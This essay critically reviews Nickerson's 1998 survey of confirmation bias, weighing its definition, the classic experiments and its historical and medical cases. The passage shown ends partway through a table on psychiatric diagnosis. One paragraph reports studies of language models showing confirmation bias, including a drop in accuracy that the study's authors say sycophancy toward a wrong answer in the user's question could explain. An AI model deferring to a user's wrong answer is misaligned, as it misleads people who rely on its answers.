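# Nickerson's 1998 Review of Confirmation Bias

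## The article, its definition and its standing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that the human mind, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Psychologists began to study the tendency in experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. The usual citation today is Raymond Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), a 46-page survey in the *Review of General Psychology*, then in its second volume.

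Nickerson, an American experimental psychologist, wrote the survey at Tufts University. He had been a senior vice president at BBN Technologies, a research and engineering company, and was the founding editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*. Two years before the survey, he published a paper on the logic of confirmation and on one of the reasoning tasks the survey covers.

Nickerson divided the review into four main parts. About twelve pages cover experiments and eight cover practical cases, including pyramid measurements, witch trials, medicine, the courts and science. Another eight pages cover explanations of the bias, and five cover whether it has any use. The rest is a short conclusion and a long list of references.

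### What kind of review it is

The article is a narrative review. Nickerson does not state how he searched the literature or his criteria for excluding studies, and he does not pool results into an average effect, as a meta-analysis would. He sometimes describes a single study, but more often lists several in support of one generalisation. Readers can learn that an effect has been found repeatedly, and roughly under what conditions, but not how large it is or how many experimenters looked for it and failed to find it. When Nickerson calls the bias "extensive and strong", he is giving his own judgement of a large literature.

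Nickerson does report problems with the evidence where he knows of them. On whether people prefer to read what agrees with them, he cites Sears and Freedman's 1967 objection that people given a choice sometimes picked material that agreed with their views, sometimes picked material that disagreed, and sometimes showed no preference. He also accepts that some of the overconfidence found in quiz experiments came from how psychologists chose the questions.

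In his last paragraph, Nickerson writes that a thoughtful reader will suspect the review is itself an example of confirmation bias. He says he can hardly rule this out, since doing so would mean denying what he takes to be a general rule. The admission is honest, but it does not correct a one-sided selection of studies. That would require a record of the search that others could repeat, which he does not provide.

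### The definition and where it stops

Nickerson defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in a manner "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Including "a hypothesis in hand" broadens the term considerably, so that it covers a guess a student formed a minute ago in a laboratory as well as a belief someone has held for forty years.

Nickerson intended the definition to be broad. Researchers had used the term "confirmation bias" for a variety of things, and instead of choosing among them he treated it as "a generic concept" that covers several narrower ideas. He says these ideas all involve the inappropriate bolstering of a claim whose truth is in question. Because the definition is so broad, a finding about one of them, such as how people pick test cases, need not apply to another, such as how they treat a report they dislike. The definition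 also leaves open whether the forms are a single bias.

The word "inappropriate" also matters, and the shorter definition omits it. A doctor who dismisses one odd laboratory result because ten others point the other way is partial to an existing belief, but whether she is bolstering it inappropriately depends on how good the ten results were. The shorter definition therefore covers cases where keeping a belief is sensible, while the longer one excludes them. Anyone who claims that a person showed the bias has to say what a fair reading of the evidence would have been.

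Nickerson then distinguishes confirmation bias from advocacy. A defence lawyer gathers evidence that helps the client and looks for weaknesses in the rest. Nickerson does not count this selective use of evidence as confirmation bias, because the lawyer does it knowingly and as a job. He reserves the term for people who build a case without realising it, and he calls the assumption that people can do this "fundamental to the concept".

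Nickerson admits that deliberate and unwitting selection of evidence are hard to tell apart in practice, as they are in politics. A politician who knowingly cites the convenient facts and omits the rest falls outside his definition of confirmation bias, as does a lawyer arguing a case. But Nickerson suspects that much of the selection in politics is unwitting, because political situations are complicated enough for well-meaning people to find support for opposite views in the same data. A politician who selects facts knowingly may give the same speech as one who does so unwittingly. Telling them apart requires knowing what each noticed while preparing it, which the historical record seldom contains.

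Among people who are unaware of their selectivity, Nickerson distinguishes motivated from unmotivated forms of the bias. In the motivated form, people defend a belief they want to keep. For example, a parent who hears two accounts of a playground fight may find the one that clears their own child more convincing. In the unmotivated form, people treat evidence one-sidedly while testing a claim in which they have no stake. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wrote in 1924 that people are remarkably good at weighing evidence in a quarrel between strangers but lose this ability when the quarrel is their own. Nickerson agrees about people's own quarrels but doubts that they judge those of strangers so well, mainly because of laboratory tasks such as guessing the rule behind three numbers. Volunteers in these tasks test their guess mostly on examples that fit it, even though they gain nothing if it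 is right.

Nickerson finds confirmation bias more surprising in people with "no material stake or obvious personal interest" than in people with a motive, and he insists that an adequate explanation must cover both. His wording is careful, since laboratory experiments remove the large motives but probably not all of them. A volunteer who has just announced a guess, for example, may well have some pride invested in it.

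Trying to prove a hypothesis wrong can also be confirmation bias, though it looks like the opposite, and Nickerson deals with this case in a few sentences. For example, a geologist who thinks a rival's theory is false might comb the data only for its failures. This one-sided search favours the geologist's own belief that the theory is false, so it counts as confirmation bias.

The move is reasonable, but it makes the bias harder to escape, since a lopsided search in either direction now qualifies. People would still count as evidence against Nickerson if they tried to refute a hypothesis they held themselves because they understood that a claim gains most from surviving a serious attack. Nickerson describes this behaviour in his conclusion and says that people seldom seem to do it naturally.

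### When evidence should change one's mind

Nickerson distinguishes logical confirmation, where an observation supports a hypothesis, from psychological confirmation, where it makes someone more confident in the hypothesis without giving them good reason to be. He thinks psychologists had neglected this difference.

Nickerson suggests that confirmation bias might be better thought of as a tendency to seek evidence that increases one's confidence "regardless of whether it should". He has in mind cases like that of a mind reader who describes a client's character in terms that fit almost anyone. The client recognises herself and believes more strongly in his powers. Her belief has been confirmed psychologically, but it has gained almost no logical support, because a man with no powers could have given the same description.

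Philosophers have argued at length over what logical confirmation is. Carl Hempel pointed out in 1945 that a white shoe seems to support the claim that all ravens are black, since that claim is equivalent to saying that all non-black things are non-ravens. Nickerson mentions the puzzle and leaves it alone. For most of his purposes he needs only the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

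likelihood ratio = P(observation, if H is true) ÷ P(observation, if H is false)

Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the odds on the hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Evidence is more diagnostic the further its ratio is from 1, in either direction.

Nickerson illustrates the point with a patient who has symptoms X and Y and must have either disease A or disease B. He gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that the two diseases are equally likely at the outset and that 80% of people with A have symptom X. One cannot conclude from this that the patient probably has A without also knowing how common X is among people with B.

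| Share of B patients with symptom X | Likelihood ratio for A | Chance that the patient has A |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% |

The bottom row is easier to understand by counting patients. Of 100 patients with A, 80 have symptom X, and of 100 patients with B, 20 do. So 100 patients have the symptom, and 80 of them have A. In the top row, the symptom is very common among patients with A but still counts slightly against A, because it is even more common among patients with B.

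The person making the diagnosis may ask for one more number, either the share of A patients who have the other symptom, Y, or the share of B patients who have X. Most people, Nickerson reports, ask about Y among the A patients. If the answer is 90%, disease A seems well supported because both of its figures are high. But if 95% of B patients have X, 99% have Y, and the symptoms occur independently within each disease, the chance of A is about 43%, and B is more likely. Asking about X among B patients would have completed the likelihood ratio for X, whereas asking about Y among A patients leaves the ratios for both symptoms incomplete.

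Psychologists use the term pseudodiagnosticity for this habit of judging a hypothesis by how well the evidence fits it, without asking how well the same evidence fits the alternatives. Nickerson's claim that the share of A patients with symptom Y does not inform the diagnosis is a little too strong. A doctor who knows that Y is rare in general learns a good deal on hearing that 90% of A patients have it. The example works only for someone who has no idea how common Y is among people with B.

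People can make this error without wanting the patient to have disease A, simply by considering only the hypothesis they started with. Nickerson cites the psychologists Doherty and Mynatt for the view that people can think about only one hypothesis at a time. In 1983, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom had gone further and argued that much of what their colleagues called confirmation bias was this same failure to consider likelihood ratios.

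### What later writers cite it for

Many later works, some of them well outside psychology, cite the article only for its definition. *Assessing Facts & Observations*, for instance, is a summary for loss-control professionals that warns that the bias will affect how they judge the causes of an injury.

Nickerson's own definition of confirmation bias has two verbs, seeking and interpreting, but later works that cite him use four. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, credits him with defining the bias as a tendency to search for, interpret, favour and recall information that supports one's beliefs. Szaszi and Terry, in *Confirmation bias*, an entry in an open-science glossary, give nearly the same four verbs and list him among four references.

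Nickerson's review does cover recall. He reports that mock jurors in a study by Pennington and Hastie were more likely to remember a statement as trial evidence if it fitted their verdict, whether or not anyone had presented it at the trial. He also cites Deanna Kuhn's finding that children and young adults remembered evidence as agreeing with their theories more than it had. The longer, four-verb definition therefore fairly summarizes the phenomena he gathered, but it is not how he defined the term. The difference matters when someone builds a test, because a person who searches for and interprets evidence fairly but remembers it selectively has the bias under the longer definition and may not have it under his.

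Berthet's work shows how much a test of confirmation bias can differ from a definition of it. Reviewing the literature 23 years after Nickerson's review, he found no reliable measure of individual differences in the bias that was based on performance instead of self-report, so he made one. Participants read a claim about an interviewee's personality, for example that the candidate is extroverted, and chose eight of twenty questions to ask. Their score was the share of chosen questions that assumed the claim was true. Berthet describes this as measuring how people weigh evidence, but participants receive none. They only choose what to ask, so the test measures how they seek evidence and does not involve recall.

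Artificial intelligence researchers also cite Nickerson, and just as loosely. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) first attributes to him a tendency to "retrieve and interpret" and later one to "seek and interpret". *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites him for a family of social and belief-related biases, which it tests with questions about stereotypes.

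Other papers keep closer to one half of Nickerson's definition. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) gave eleven language models the number-triplet task and found that all of them favoured tests that fitted their current guess. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found that nearly all of the nine models it tested accepted new facts more readily when the facts supported their present conclusion. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) put a wrong answer in the user's question before the model began to search. This lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that, because the wrong answer came from the user rather than the model, trust in the user or sycophancy would explain the drop just as well as confirmation bias does.

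## The forms of the bias and the experiments behind them

### Testing a guess on cases that fit it

Wason (1960) introduced the number-triplet task in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, using 29 psychology undergraduates. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule, which they had to discover by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted the rule. The students also wrote down why they had chosen each set, and Wason asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

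Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt. Twenty-two announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of eight triplets before announcing a rule, and the 22 had tried an average of fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a triplet that conflicted with any reason they had written down.

Suppose a student believes that the rule is "successive even numbers" when it is actually "increasing numbers". If she tests only triplets that fit her guess, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, the answer will always be yes, because successive even numbers are also increasing numbers. Only a triplet that breaks her own rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can show her that it is too narrow. Testing triplets that fit her guess works well if she believes that the rule is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "successive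 even numbers", because she can try 1, 2, 3 and the answer will be no.

Ten of the 22 students found the right rule at their second announcement, which shows that many could eliminate a guess once they knew it was wrong. But in more than half of cases, the first triplet a student tried after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in new words. In one of Wason's examples, a woman moved from "two is added each time" to the middle number being the average of the other two, then to equal gaps, then to adding the same number each time, before she reached the answer after 17 minutes.

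Wason's 1960 paper does not contain the term "confirmation bias", although Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, credits him with coining it for this behaviour. Wason wrote of induction by "simple enumeration", Bacon's phrase for collecting confirming instances. He also considered another explanation, that students familiar with number-series puzzles had assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. He thought this might explain a first mistake but probably not a second or third.

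N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that one cannot tell from a triplet what the person who chose it was trying to do. Someone who tries 3, 5, 7 may want to support "increasing by two" or to rule out "ascending even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and new experiments, in which some participants understood falsification but many did not. The reasons participants wrote down for their choices only partly answer the objection. One student repeatedly wrote that she chose a triplet "to test this theory", which does not show whether she was trying to confirm the theory or refute it.

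Klayman and Ha (1987) made a more damaging criticism in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They called the students' habit a positive-test strategy, meaning that people test a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a yes. How often such tests expose an error depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, as Klayman and Ha's examples for the hypothesis "increasing by two" illustrate.

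| True rule | Trying a triplet that fits the guess | Trying a triplet that breaks the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Always yes, so the error stays hidden | 2, 4, 7 gets a yes and exposes the error |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and exposes the error | 4, 6, 2 gets a yes and exposes the error |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and exposes the error | Always no, so the error stays hidden |

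Wason had designed his task to match the top row. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed that they can often guess which test is better. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have an illness, and someone uses a theory to pick out 100 people as likely to have it, of whom 60 do. Examining one of the people picked out gives a 40% chance of finding a healthy person and so proving the theory wrong. Among the other 900 people, 40 are ill, so examining one of them gives only about a 4% chance of proving the theory wrong.

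If a theory picks out about the right number of cases, a positive test is (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely to expose an error as a negative test, where p is the share of cases that have the property. Positive tests therefore do better whenever fewer than half of cases have the property, which Klayman and Ha think is usually true. In Wason's task the property was rare enough, but typical guesses picked out too few cases. About one triplet in six is in increasing order, and guesses such as "increasing by two" cover far fewer.

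Klayman and Ha accepted that people favour positive tests, which examine cases they expect to have a property. Many experimenters had replicated this finding in similar tasks. But Klayman and Ha doubted that it amounted to avoiding refutation. They argued that psychologists had confused testing cases one expects to lack a property with testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. They also accepted that people overuse positive tests, using them even where they work badly.

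Jonathan Evans, a British psychologist of reasoning, argued in 1989 that people confirm "because they cannot think of the way to falsify", since positive information comes to mind much more easily than negative information. He pointed out that telling participants to look for disconfirming cases usually failed to improve their results. An experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues supports his view. They kept Wason's rule but labeled triplets DAX or MED instead of right or wrong. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they now had two rules to test positively. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), however, suggests that people can think of ways to falsify when the task is simpler. Students who only had to assess a hypothesis consistently tried to disconfirm it, but they changed strategy when they also had to think one up.

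Nickerson accepts much of this but keeps the name confirmation bias. He argues that when a positive test happens to refute a guess, the person has learned something they were not looking for, since people seldom choose a triplet in order to prove their guess wrong. In response to Evans, Nickerson doubts that a preference for positive information explains every form of the bias, and he adds that the preference itself needs explaining. Perhaps using negative information takes more effort than people care to make.

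Nickerson's answer to Klayman and Ha is weaker than it looks. It depends on what people intend, and Wetherick said people's intentions could not be inferred from their triplets. Nickerson's broader definition also depends on the word "inappropriate", but it is hard to see what is inappropriate about using a positive test when that test is the one most likely to expose a mistake.

### The four cards

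Wason's other famous task uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they would turn over to test the statement that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, since only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would make the statement false. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

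Scientists do no better on the card task. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2019) describes a study in which Michael Mahoney gave 84 physicists, biologists, psychologists and sociologists a version with numbers and colours. Fewer than 10% picked both of the right cards.

For years psychologists cited such results as evidence of confirmation bias, but the choice of A is evidence against the simplest version of that claim. Someone who wanted to avoid falsifying the statement would leave A alone, because it might have a 7 behind it. The safe cards are B and 4, because nothing on their backs could contradict the statement. Nickerson makes this point and notes that people choose A at least as often as 4. He allows that they may turn over A hoping for an even number, but the choice is correct whatever they hope for. Evans's explanation, that people choose A and 4 because the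 statement mentions them, does not depend on any such hope.

The right choice also changes if the statement is about a population instead of four cards. A person who wants to find out whether all ravens are black should look at ravens. Searching non-black things for a raven is like turning over the 7, and it is nearly pointless because there are so many non-black things and so few ravens. Several researchers in the 1990s, including Nickerson, worked out that the best choice depends on how common the two properties are. Bishop reports that the usual choices make sense when both are rare.

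Nickerson suggests that people apply a sound everyday method to a laboratory puzzle where it fails. That is plausible, though in Mahoney's version, as Bishop presents it, the instructions explicitly limited the hypothesis to the four cards. People often do better with familiar content, but this result has been inconsistent. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that a version based on a British postal rule helped older Britons, who remembered the rule, but not younger ones, and that similar material did not help Americans. Nickerson concludes that confirmation bias is one of several influences on the task and not always the most important, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

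### Finding what one looks for

People who test a guess about another person can change the evidence as they collect it. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave 58 women at the University of Minnesota a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert. Each had to choose 12 questions from a list of 26 to find out whether a stranger matched the description. Women testing for extraversion chose more questions usually asked of extraverts, such as what the person would do to liven up a party, while women testing for introversion chose more about shyness and disliking loud parties.

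In a second study, 40 pairs of students carried out the interview. Twelve judges, who did not know the hypothesis and heard only the answers, rated people questioned as possible extraverts as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than people questioned as possible introverts. The difference was reliable on four of ten scales and barely reliable on all ten combined (p = 0.04), so the evidence that the questions changed people's behaviour is weaker than the evidence about which questions the women chose.

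Participants' choice of questions did not depend on whether 7 or 23 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, or on whether there was a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions. Only two of the 30 contestants for the prize planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and Snyder and Swann tossed a coin to decide which of them won.

The list of questions may have produced some of this result. Before the experiment, nine students had sorted the questions by whether one would ask them of people already known to be extraverts or introverts. They put 21 of the 26 questions in one of those two groups, and the rest covered topics such as favourite charities. A fair-minded participant could balance one leading question against another, but she had few plain questions that would separate extraverts from introverts. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth-Marom suggested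 that participants assumed the hypothesis was true and chose the questions least awkward to answer, in which case their choices partly reflected tact.

Leading questions can mislead bystanders too. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argued that observers assume a questioner has grounds for asking, and so treat the question itself as evidence about the person being asked.

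When an interviewer's expectation changes how the other person behaves, psychologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The judges in Minnesota were hearing a real difference in behaviour. In misperception, the behaviour stays the same and only the observer's reading of it changes. To isolate misperception, an experimenter has to prevent any contact between the two people.

Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, showed 70 Princeton students a videotape of a nine-year-old girl called Hannah. Some saw her in a bare, fenced schoolyard and learned that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw her in a tree-lined park and learned that her parents were a lawyer and a writer. Half of each group then watched the same 12-minute tape of Hannah answering 25 test questions, getting some easy ones wrong and some hard ones right.

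Students who saw only her background placed her close to her actual school grade. Among those who also watched the tape of her taking the test, the students who thought she was well-off rated her above her grade, and the students who thought she was poor rated her below it. The first group estimated that she had answered 94% of the easy questions correctly, while the second group estimated 79%. The first group also thought the test was harder.

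Social background does correlate with school results, which could justify different initial expectations, but it does not explain why the gap between the groups grew after they watched the test. A performance that fits both expectations equally well has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should leave the gap unchanged. Darley and Gross also considered that the students who saw only the background might have formed the same opinions but not reported them. They had promised anonymity to discourage this, but they could not rule it out. In that case, the test tape gave people an excuse to report a prejudice they already had.

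The tape was also deliberately ambiguous. *Actions Speak Louder* describes three experiments in which students watched a child behave normally or abnormally, with or without a diagnostic label. The child's behaviour affected the students' ratings more than the label did. Expectations probably matter most when there is little other evidence.

Robert Rosenthal's experiments on experimenters in the early 1960s mix misperception with self-fulfilling prophecy. He told students that their laboratory rats came from a bright or a dull strain, but he had drawn them all at random from one colony. The "bright" rats learned better. Born calls the results unambiguous, but no single pair of groups differed significantly, and the difference reached p = 0.02 only when Rosenthal pooled five classes. Born points out that the students may have handled or trained the rats differently instead of misreading them.

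A later study described by Born rules out a real difference in the animals' behaviour. In it, 157 veterinary students scored the social behaviour of pigs in two videos, one of which supposedly showed an especially sociable breed. Both videos used the same footage, with one mirrored. The students recorded more friendly acts and fewer hostile ones in the "sociable" pigs, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. This is much better evidence of misperception than the results with rats.

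It is less certain how much such effects matter in ordinary life. The social psychologist Lee Jussim describes a past period of "great enthusiasm" for them, when scholars often concluded that expectations were a major way people create social reality. Experiments with ambiguous tapes and arranged interviews cannot establish this, because they remove most of the information people normally have about one another.

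### Favouring and keeping a belief

People can protect an opinion before they meet any evidence, by choosing what to read. Of the forms Nickerson lists, this one has the weakest support. Sears and Freedman found no consistent preference for material that readers agreed with, and traced people's choices partly to their education, their social status and how useful the material seemed. They allowed that people might, over years, arrange to hear mostly from those who agree with them. Nickerson adds that people may take their beliefs from their associates, so sharing beliefs with associates is weak evidence that a person chose them for that reason.

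The evidence for myside bias is firmer. People asked about a controversial question give more reasons for their own side than for the other. David Perkins and colleagues found that participants could produce opposing reasons when told to, and Perkins and two co-authors later took this to mean that participants lacked the motivation to give those reasons, not the ability. But Jonathan Baron found that many people rate a one-sided argument above one that considers both sides, so some of them may leave out the other side because they think that makes a better argument.

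People are also more critical of arguments that contradict their beliefs. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that participants spent longer on such arguments, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*) recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better done and more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides reported being more committed to their original views.

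Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents, recruited in 2014. Both experiments used scales from −8 to 8 for all ratings.

| Measure | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the pro-deterrence study minus that of the other | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Convincingness of the pro-deterrence study minus that of the other | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
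| Reported change of attitude towards the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

The results replicated closely, but Guess and Coppock reject the usual reading of the bottom row. Everyone in the experiment saw both studies, so the experiment compares people who already disagreed and cannot isolate the effect of the evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. There was a hint of this in 1979, when both supporters and opponents, before reading the details and criticisms, shifted towards whichever result they had just seen.

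The bottom row also records how much people thought their attitudes had changed, which may differ from the change found by comparing their attitudes before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and they also observed polarization in reported change. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who started out neutral and took a side. They found that the first kind of change did occur, but infrequently. The finding that people grade evidence with bias has therefore held up better than the idea that mixed evidence normally drives them further apart, which has not held up well.

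People can also favour a belief because they formed it first. Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme showed people 60 coloured chips, one after another, and asked which of two urns they came from. The first 30 chips favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other by the same amount, so at the end the chances were even. Participants still leaned towards the urn favoured by the first 30 chips. Paying less attention to the later chips would produce the same result, so the experiment does not establish that participants misread them. A study by Gordon Pitz and colleagues provides stronger evidence of misreading, because its participants sometimes counted evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it.

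Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed in 1975 that people can keep a belief even after the evidence for it has been completely discredited. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told some that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly. The researchers had fixed these scores in advance and later told the participants so, but those who had received good scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad ones. In a follow-up, people who had only watched someone else do the task, and had also heard the explanation, showed the same persistence. Richard Nisbett and Ross suggested that participants had meanwhile thought of other reasons why they, or the person they watched, might be good or bad at the task, and still believed those reasons after learning that the scores were fake.

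The same search for supporting reasons may explain why people are too sure of their answers in quizzes. Well-calibrated people get about 80% of answers right when they are 80% confident, but in most experiments the share is lower. Peter Juslin objected that psychologists tend to pick questions on which normally reliable clues mislead, and that overconfidence largely disappears when questions are drawn at random from a natural set. Nickerson finds this argument "forceful", at least for quizzes of this kind.

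He replies that overconfidence also appears outside such quizzes. He cites the poor correlation between people's estimates of how well they recognise faces and their actual performance, but this shows only that the estimates are inaccurate, not that they are too high. His other example is better, since people do overrate how well they have understood a text. In several experiments, asking people for reasons against their answers has reduced their overconfidence, though it has seldom eliminated it. One would expect such a reduction if they had been gathering only reasons in favour. Weather forecasters, who find out within a day or so whether they were right, are fairly well calibrated without such prompting.

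## The cases from history, medicine, law and science

In the experiments, researchers usually knew what a fair reading of the evidence would be, because they had created the evidence. Nickerson's cases from outside the laboratory lack this advantage. By his definition, a case counts as confirmation bias only if people favoured a belief more than the evidence warranted and did so without realising it, but he seldom checks either condition. He also took many of the historical cases from popular books, and some of the information he took from them is wrong.

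### Pyramids, witches and Vietnam

One of Nickerson's better cases is the search for hidden numbers in the Great Pyramid. In 1859 John Taylor noticed that twice the length of the pyramid's base, divided by its height, is close to π. Charles Piazzi Smyth then found many more matches. For example, the base was 365 times the width of a casing stone, and the height multiplied by a billion was roughly the distance to the sun. Erich von Däniken later used such matches to argue that extraterrestrials had visited the earth.

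Nickerson follows the science writer Martin Gardner, who pointed out that a complicated building offers many lengths and that nothing limits what one may do with them. For example, twenty measurements give 190 ratios of a longer length to a shorter one. If one may also move the decimal point, each ratio has slightly less than a 1% chance of falling within 1% of any given target, so the chance that at least one does is about 80%. Even if a match were certain when the builders had encoded the target number, it would be only about 1.25 times as likely as when they had not. Smyth seems to have been sincere, so the case fits Nickerson's definition well. The archaeologist Flinders Petrie, who had taken Smyth's theory seriously, surveyed the pyramid in the early 1880s and found the base several feet shorter than the theory required.

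The witch trials fit less well. Nickerson calls them a "particularly horrific case" of the bias at work in a whole society, and he repeats the Victorian writer Charles Mackay's figure of 40,000 executions in England in the first 80 years of the 17th century. Purkiss writes in *Witchcraft* that English courts tried no more than 2,000 people in the whole period and executed a quarter of them, or about 500. The historian Ronald Hutton estimates about 1,000 executions for England and Wales, according to Sky History's *Unlucky 13*. Mackay's figure is at least 40 times too high. It would be about right for the whole of Europe, where both Purkiss and Voltmer, in *Witch Hunts*, put executions between 30,000 and 60,000. In *The Witch Mania*, his chapter on the subject, Mackay dismissed an earlier writer, Hutchinson, who had thought the persecution milder in England than on the Continent.

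The smaller number matters to the argument because it reflects how courts treated the evidence. Purkiss says most English judges were highly sceptical about magical powers. According to the historian James Sharpe, few educated people could flatly deny that witchcraft existed, but many doubted particular allegations because the evidence was poor. People who believe in witches but still acquit the accused for lack of proof are not showing confirmation bias.

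Nickerson's main evidence from the witch trials is that some courts had special rules for witchcraft. He quotes the French jurist Jean Bodin, who argued that judges should almost never acquit an accused sorcerer, because ordinary procedure would not convict one witch in a million. But Bodin was openly arguing for a lower standard of proof, so he is a poor example of a bias that is supposed to be unwitting. Mackay's anecdotes would have been better evidence, if Mackay has the details right. In one, a Scottish servant named Gellie Duncan refused to confess under torture. Her accusers attributed this to a mark of the devil that they had not yet found on her body, so her refusal counted against her just as a confession would have.

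On Vietnam, Nickerson cites the historian Barbara Tuchman, who argued that once a government has adopted a policy, everything it does afterwards "becomes an effort to justify it". She blamed "wooden-headedness", by which she meant judging a situation by fixed ideas and ignoring contrary signs. Officials who ignore contrary signs may have confirmation bias, but Nickerson's definition excludes those who see the signs and defend the policy anyway, because they are deliberately acting as advocates.

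For the war to count as confirmation bias, American leaders must have privately believed the optimistic reports. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that they mostly did not. On their account, successive presidents knew victory was unlikely and kept fighting because they thought losing would be worse. Nickerson suspects that much political selectivity is unwitting, which may be right in general, but he offers no support for it in the case of Vietnam.

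### Doctors and their first guesses

Bleeding and purging were used as treatments for centuries. Nickerson suggests that people noticed the patients who recovered after treatment and paid less attention to those who died or who recovered without it. If 70 of every 100 patients recover after bleeding, but 85 would have recovered without it, the treatment is killing people even though most patients recover.

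The explanation is plausible, but Nickerson has no direct evidence of how these doctors reasoned. A doctor who bled every patient had no untreated patients for comparison, so even a fair-minded doctor could have made the same mistake. Nickerson also blames the physicians' reverence for Galen, whose books were their main source of knowledge about the body for 1,500 years. Trusting an authority too much is a different fault from misreading one's own cases.

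Nickerson's evidence on modern medicine comes from studies. Doctors tend to form one or a few hypotheses very early in a consultation, and some studies found that a common cause of wrong diagnoses was failing to think of the right hypothesis. Doctors need an early guess to know what to ask about, but they show bias if they then look only for support or read neutral findings as support. Nickerson cites studies that reported both.

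Nickerson cites a study at a walk-in clinic in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked physicians to estimate each patient's chance of having pneumonia. Chest X-rays showed pneumonia in only about 20% of the patients whose chance the physicians had put at 80 to 90%. The physicians rated a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so they do not seem to have been exaggerating the risk to be safe.

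The estimates were far too high, but the reason is unclear from the estimates alone. Suppose that 5% of the patients have pneumonia and that a patient's symptoms are five times as likely with the disease as without it. The patient's chance of having pneumonia is then about 21%. A physician who weighed the symptoms correctly but ignored how rare pneumonia is, and started from even odds, would say 83%. Neglecting the disease's rarity could therefore produce the whole discrepancy, even if the physician didn't favour any diagnosis.

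*Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses* (Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2011) reported a later experiment that recorded how 75 psychiatrists searched for information. They first read a description of a 65-year-old man who had apparently taken an overdose of sleeping pills. The researchers had written it so that most readers would wrongly suspect depression, and 73 of the 75 did. The psychiatrists then saw 12 one-line summaries, six pointing to depression and six to Alzheimer's disease, but the full details, which they could request for as many summaries as they liked, strongly favoured Alzheimer's.

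| Details the psychiatrist asked for | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| More for their first diagnosis than against it | 10 (13%) | 70% |
| Equal numbers for and against | 32 (43%) | 47% |
| More against their first diagnosis than for it | 33 (44%) | 27% |

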